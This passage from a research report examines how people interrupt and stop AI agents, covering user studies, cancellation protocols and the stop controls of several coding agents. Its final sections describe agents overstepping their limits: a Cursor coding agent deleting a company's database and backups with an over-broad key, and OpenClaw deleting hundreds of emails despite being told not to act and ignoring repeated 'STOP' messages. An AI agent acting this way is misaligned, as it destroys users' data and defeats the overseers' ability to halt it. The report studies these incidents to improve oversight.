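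The method also excludes many possible cancellations. During checking, the researchers discarded 13,778 candidate episodes, about 1,800 of them because the session had ended before the agent could complete the task. This made sense for a study of mistakes, because an unfinished task doesn't prove that the agent went wrong. But some of those sessions may have ended early because the developer gave up.

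Tang and colleagues warn that developers now bear the burden of mistakes by reviewing the agent's work as it happens, and that this is unlikely to continue as more agents run for longer and in the background. Their evidence is about how much current sessions depend on developers, and doesn't compare those sessions with unattended runs.

### Stepping in while watching a browser agent

Coding logs seldom capture what a person saw just before stepping in. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded this for people using a browser agent. Twenty participants each did ten set tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten they chose themselves. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, highlighted each click or entry on the page before carrying it out. Participants could let it continue, pause it or take over, and the software saved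 a snapshot of the page at every step.

A set task took 117 seconds on average, and the participant was in control for 24 of them. In the tasks participants chose themselves, they were in control for 14 of 86 seconds. Their accounts afterwards gave three main reasons for stepping in:

- **Errors.** The agent chose the wrong item, acted too early or got stuck in a loop. In one case, it picked a location filter before it had finished searching for the product.
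- **Preferences.** The agent's choices didn't suit the user. Sometimes it had overlooked a stated condition, such as shoes under $100, and sometimes the user had never stated one.
- **Difficult pages.** The agent struggled with menus or with tests meant to keep out bots. Some participants also took over in advance to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo.

The clearest example of a display leading someone to step in is when it shows the agent going against a preference the user hadn't stated. Participants who asked the agent to buy toothpaste often hadn't named a brand, and realised they cared about it only when they saw the agent choosing one they didn't want. No error message or automatic check would have alerted them, because the agent had followed its instructions. A final check of the cart might also have revealed the problem, but by then the agent could have taken several more steps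 with the wrong product.

Guo and colleagues also measured what happened after participants stepped in. They treated each unbroken stretch of steps taken by the user as one intervention and calculated

handback rate = interventions after which the agent acted again / all interventions.

A high rate means the user usually corrected something and let the agent continue, while a low rate means the user usually finished the task alone. The researchers sorted participants into four groups using this rate and three other measures of how often, how much and when people stepped in. "Collaborative" users stepped in early and gave control back. "Hands-on" users stepped in often, usually late, and sometimes gave control back. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and tended to keep control. "Hands-off" users almost never stepped in.

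The handback rate comes closer than any coding log to separating a correction from a permanent stop, but someone who stopped the agent and took no further action would not count as having intervened. Participants could also try a task up to three times, and the researchers kept only the attempt each participant chose to submit, so abandoned attempts are missing from the data.

These participants also had unusual reasons to watch, because the researchers paid them to work with the agent and it showed them every action in advance. The results show what people notice when they are already looking, but not how often they would look if they had other work to do.

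It was hard to predict when someone would step in, even from the page and the earlier steps. Guo and colleagues trained models to do this and tested them on 251 steps. Users intervened at 37 of them. The published rates imply that the best model caught eight of the 37 and raised eight false alarms, which made it as accurate overall as always predicting that the user would do nothing. The same screen can evidently lead one person to step in and another to wait, perhaps because only the first cares about a detail such as the brand of toothpaste.

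### Deep-research and cloud runs

No company appears to have published figures on how often people cancel deep-research runs or agents working in the cloud, and the coding figures are a poor substitute. New users stop 5% of Claude Code turns. If people stopped research runs at the same rate per run, 5% would end early. If they instead stopped them at the same rate per minute, and every Claude Code turn lasted 45 seconds, about three-quarters of 20-minute runs would end early. The second estimate rests on a crude assumption and is implausible, but the gap between the two shows how little we can learn about longer runs from the coding data.

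The closest public data on research tools come from Asta, a service that answers scientific questions. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 queries to two of its tools. One writes a report with citations, typically in about two minutes, and the other returns a list of papers in about half a minute. The researchers looked at whether a slow response made people less likely to send another query.

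For the report tool, about 11% of users never sent another query, and this share was stable for waits of up to five minutes. For the paper search, the share who left rose by a tenth when the response took more than a minute. People seem to accept a longer wait when they expect a report. Failures mattered much more than waits. Only 10% of first-time users who got an error came back, compared with 53% of those whose first query succeeded.

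These figures measure whether people return, not whether they wait. A user who closed the page after one minute and came back the next day would count as having stayed. The main user actions that Haddad and colleagues analyse, such as opening a section or clicking a citation, all happen after the response arrives.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's usage data for Codex, which can run in the cloud. More than 10% of users had at least three agents running at once at some point each week. The main measures of heavy use cover the amount and difficulty of the work, how long agents run and how many run together, but not how often users stop them. When adding up running time, the researchers left out gaps of more than 30 minutes, most of which occurred because Codex was waiting for the user. Some users evidently left an agent's question unanswered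 for more than half an hour, and they are unlikely to have been watching for mistakes.

Even if companies released cancellation counts for research tools, interpreting them would require knowing what else users could do during a run. One deep-research user interviewed by Pan and colleagues sometimes wanted to tell the agent to explore more broadly and not get stuck in details. This user would send a message if the product accepted them during a run, but could otherwise only wait or cancel. A product that doesn't accept messages could therefore have more cancellations than one that does, even if its agent were just as good.

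### What an interruption log leaves out

Suppose three people stop the congestion-charge run at minute five. One stops it because the agent is searching for nitrogen dioxide, another because five minutes is too long, and the third because they have just found the answer in a newspaper. The log entry is the same for all three. What they do next may help to distinguish them, because the first will probably send a corrected question and the third may send nothing. But the second could also send nothing, as could the first if they decide to do the research by hand.

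The studies differ in how much they record beyond that entry:

| Study | Separates a correction from a permanent stop | Records what the user could see | Shows how the stopped run would have ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly, through inferred reasons | Not reported | No |
| Baumann and colleagues | Only if the next message makes it clear | The agent's actions, but not how the screen showed them | No |
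| Tang and colleagues | No, since they study objections | The conversation and some of the actions | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Partly, through the handback rate | Yes, a snapshot at each step | No |

The categories researchers use can lose detail. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, labels each objection as a correction, a rejection of the agent's work or an interruption. Someone who interrupts to correct the agent fits two of these categories but receives only one label. Recording the interruption and its purpose separately would avoid this and also make it possible to count cancellations.

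Even if we knew what was on the screen, we wouldn't know whether the user had read it. A log could help by recording when the user last opened the agent's window and which details they expanded. If a user opened the list of searches ten seconds before cancelling, the list is a likely cause. If they had only just returned to the window after 15 minutes, the elapsed time is at least as likely a cause.

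None of the studies can show what would have happened if the user had waited. In simulations such as the one in *When Users Change Their Mind*, researchers can find out by repeating the task without the interruption. A company could do something similar with real cancellations by letting hidden copies of some stopped runs continue, with the users' consent and without access to anything the copies could damage. For a research agent that only reads public web pages, this would cost a few dollars per run and give the first direct estimate of how many cancelled reports would have been worth waiting for.

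## What happens after the user presses stop

A stop button sends a message to the program that runs the agent. The program then has to end the model's response and stop any tools or helper agents that are running. Some of this work can continue after the screen shows the run as stopped. Stopping the run does not undo actions the agent has already completed, such as sending an email.

### From the button to the agent

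The Agent Client Protocol, the format that connects code editors to agents, has rules for each stage of a cancellation. Suppose the user in the congestion-charge example runs the research from such an editor and presses stop while the agent is downloading a study. According to the Agent Client Protocol's *Prompt Turn*, which covers the stable first version, this should happen:

1. The editor sends the agent program a cancel message that names the session, and immediately marks every unfinished tool call as cancelled.
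2. The program stops its requests to the model and its tool calls "as soon as possible".
3. It sends any remaining updates, such as the result of a search that finished in the meantime.
4. It reports that the run ended because the user cancelled it.

The editor changes the labels before the work has ended, so the display can briefly show a download as cancelled while it is still running. Only the report in step 4 confirms that the run has stopped. The protocol requires this report but sets no deadline for it, and only recommends stopping the model and the tools.

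The agent program also has to pass the stop on to the model. In a code example in Mintlify's *Handling prompts*, the program attaches an abort signal to each model request, and the cancel message triggers that signal. If a developer left out the signal, the program would receive the cancel message but the model would keep writing.

Tools can be slower to stop than the model. The second version of the Agent Client Protocol, still a preview, lets the user cancel one tool call or terminal command without stopping the rest of the run, if the agent supports this. The agent first confirms that it has accepted the request, but according to the protocol this "does not mean the work has stopped". A later update gives the outcome, which may be that the tool finished before the agent could cancel it.

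Requests for permission need their own rule. Suppose an agent has asked to delete a folder, and the user presses stop but then accidentally clicks "allow". Under the second version, the program must treat the request as refused once the user cancels, and should ignore answers that arrive after the cancellation is complete. The Agent Client Protocol's *Cancellation* gives an example of an agent waiting for permission to read a sensitive file and to change a project. The agent withdraws both requests before reporting that it has stopped.

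Stopping can also discard a correction. In the second version, an agent may hold a message that arrives while it is working and add it to the conversation later, but a cancel message drops anything still held. If the user typed "I meant traffic, not pollution" and pressed stop before the agent added it to the conversation, they would have to send it again.

### Work in the background

An agent can start work that doesn't depend on its current response, such as a test server or a helper agent. The first version of the Agent Client Protocol had no way to report that this work was still running after a run ended. According to the protocol, the second version adds a list of background commands, tool calls and helper agents. The ordinary cancel message leaves everything on this list running. To stop all of it, the editor has to close the session. This option became part of the stable protocol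 in April 2026, according to *Session Close is stabilized* (2026).

An agent can be idle under the protocol while its helpers are still working. Agents don't have to report background work, so a missing list doesn't show that nothing is running.

Leaving background work running after the user presses stop can be useful, because a developer who interrupts a coding agent to correct it may still want the test server. But if a helper agent is still changing the wrong files, the developer needs a second control to stop it and has to know that the control exists.

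Several coding agents separate the two controls in this way:

- **Claude Code:** The Escape key stops the current response or tool call. To end all background subagents, the user presses Ctrl+X and Ctrl+K, then repeats this within three seconds to confirm, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*.
- **Devin:** In the command-line version of this agent from the company Cognition, Escape or Ctrl+C interrupts the agent. The user cancels a subagent by selecting it in a panel and pressing X, according to Cognition's *Keyboard shortcuts*.
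- **Codex:** An interrupt leaves background terminals running and a separate "/stop" command ends them, according to *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop*, which appears to be a copy of a change to Codex's code.

The same key can also do different things on different screens. In a Claude Code conversation, Escape interrupts the agent. In agent view, the overview of background sessions, Escape returns the user to the command line while the sessions keep running. In Devin's subagent panel, it only closes the panel or goes back a level. A user in a hurry could press Escape, see the agent disappear from the screen and assume it had stopped.

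### What can be halted and what can be undone

The table describes what a working stop can do in common cases. It is partly an inference from how these programs work.

| Work at the moment of the stop | What the stop can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The model is writing its next step | End the response almost at once | The text received so far |
| The agent is reading a web page | Abandon the page | Nothing outside the run |
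| A command is changing files | End the command | The changes already made |
| A helper agent is working in the background | Often nothing without a separate control | Whatever the helper does next |
| The agent has asked a shop's server to place an order | Nothing if the server has accepted the request | An order to cancel with the shop |
| The agent has sent an email | Nothing | An email that the recipient can read |

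Some products let the user undo some of the agent's actions. In Claude Code, pressing Escape twice lets the user restore the code, the conversation or both to an earlier point. This would reverse a bad edit, but it would not recall an email the agent had sent since that point.

Stopping an agent can also cause harm if it happens between two actions that belong together. Suppose an agent is moving a train booking to a later departure. It cancels the old ticket, and the user presses stop before it buys the new one. The user now has no ticket, which is worse than either finishing the task or never starting it. The expected harm in the stopping rule covered only what the agent might do if it continued, so here the user should also count the harm from stopping halfway. A user who can see that the agent has just cancelled the old ticket may do better to let it buy the new one.

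### Partial results, continuing and cost

After an interruption, Claude Code keeps the work done so far, and the user can send a new instruction in the same conversation. The Agent Client Protocol also allows this. The new instruction builds on everything before the stop but doesn't automatically restart the interrupted step.

*Universal Deep Research* (Belcak and Molchanov, 2025) describes a prototype research agent from NVIDIA that users can stop at any point. If the agent has processed at least one result by then, a button appears that produces a preliminary report from what it has gathered. This suits a user who has waited long enough and will accept a shorter answer, but it does little for someone whose agent misread the question, since the report would be based on the same misreading. The prototype doesn't let users redirect a run in progress, so they can only stop it or wait.

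Stopping a run saves only the computation that has not yet happened. If a research run would have cost three dollars and its costs build up evenly, stopping a third of the way through saves two dollars' worth of computation. Whether the user pays for the other dollar's worth depends on the company's billing rules and on whether the user has a subscription or pays by use. The protocol lets agents report a session's cost so far during a run, but doesn't require them to. If an agent does report it, an editor could show the user what they had already spent when they pressed stop.

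### Stopping a run from a phone

A user who has left the computer needs a way to stop an agent remotely. Claude Code has a feature that connects a phone or another browser to a session on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Remote Control*, the connected device shows the subagents and workflows already running in the background, and the user can stop one of them from there. The feature has to be active on the session first, and it requires a claude.ai account, so developers who reach the model through an Anthropic API key or Amazon's cloud service can't use it.

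GitHub says Copilot similarly lets people start work in VS Code or on the command line and finish it from a phone.

These features need a connection to the computer where the agent is working, so a user should try the remote stop on a harmless task before relying on it for a risky one.

### Incidents in which people could not stop an agent

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected public reports of failures between people and AI agents. They started with 3,754 records from two repositories, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they read the source reports for 950 candidates and excluded 255 that lacked a deployed agent, an actual failure, or a breakdown between the agent and a person, which left 695 incidents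 from 2016 to 2026.

The researchers identified 12 types of failure in the incidents, and one incident could belong to several. They also recorded how autonomous the agent was. Autonomy was low when a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and high when the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or observed. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed well on both the types and the autonomy level.

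Two of the types concern stopping:

| Type of failure | All incidents | High autonomy | Low autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Someone tried to stop the agent, override it or hand over to a human, and this failed | 42 | 17 | 25 |
| Whole collection | 695 | 242 | 453 |

People had too little time to intervene in all 60 incidents of the first type, which make up about 9% of the 695 incidents in the collection. The agent was working with high autonomy in 54 of the 60. An attempt to regain control failed in all 42 incidents of the other type, 17 of which involved high autonomy. So 54 out of 60 and 17 out of 42 are the shares of each type that involved high autonomy, not the rates at which people lacked time to intervene or failed to stop an agent.

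An agent can act too fast for the user to stop it. In one case, a coding agent in Cursor was doing routine work for the company PocketOS. It used an access key that allowed more than its owner intended, and deleted the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Even a user who was watching would have had little chance to stop it, unless the agent had first asked for permission.

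In other cases, people had time to act but couldn't stop the system. An Australian telecommunications company's software kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Most of the 25 low-autonomy cases are of a different kind. For example, users of Replika, a companion chatbot, told it to stop making sexual advances, but it continued.

The collection can't show how often stopping fails, because successful stops seldom become news. Suppose users press stop 10,000 times, the agent keeps going 20 times, and journalists report five of those failures. The collection would contain five failed stops and none of the 9,980 that worked. Wang and colleagues warn that public reports may also contain too many severe cases, consumer products and stories from English-language media. Failures that companies catch internally, or that nobody notices, rarely appear. The researchers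 draw no conclusions from differences between the counts.

Their search also missed relevant reports. When they checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over, 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, about 230 incidents are missing, roughly a quarter of the relevant incidents in the two repositories. All 23 fit the existing failure types, so the omissions affect the counts more than the list of types.

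Neither repository records how many actions the agent took after the last human input or whether the result could be undone, though these details would be the most useful for studying displays.

### The OpenClaw email deletions

One of the 17 high-autonomy cases involved Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment. In February 2026, Yue asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it, "don't action until I tell you to," but it began deleting emails anyway.

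Screenshots on Willison's blog show Yue's messages to the agent. At 6:00 pm she asked it to describe what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued, and a comment in its commands read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The deletions ended only when she killed all the processes on the machine, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). Wang and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails, and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) also puts it in the hundreds. These accounts depend largely on Yue's own posts and screenshots, but the messages show the attempts to stop the agent minute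 by minute.

Yue had tried the same instruction on a small test inbox, where it worked. She says the real inbox was so large that the program had to condense the earlier conversation to make room, and lost the instruction not to act. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also deleted the instructions she could find telling the agent to be proactive.

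Losing the instruction could explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued after Yue sent four messages. She typed them into the same conversation where she gave the agent its tasks. They may have waited while a command worked through the inbox, or the model may have processed them and continued. A cancel message like the one in the Agent Client Protocol goes to the program that runs the agent, which can end the work regardless of how the model responds. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in other incidents, where people regained control only from outside the conversation, for example through a second device or an administrator.

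Yue was watching the display during the run, noticed the trouble and rightly decided to stop the agent. Of the five conditions for a well-founded cancellation, only the last one failed, so a clearer display would have made little difference. A stop control on the phone that reached the program directly would have helped. Limiting the agent's access would have worked even without such a control, because an agent that can label emails but not delete them can't empty an inbox.
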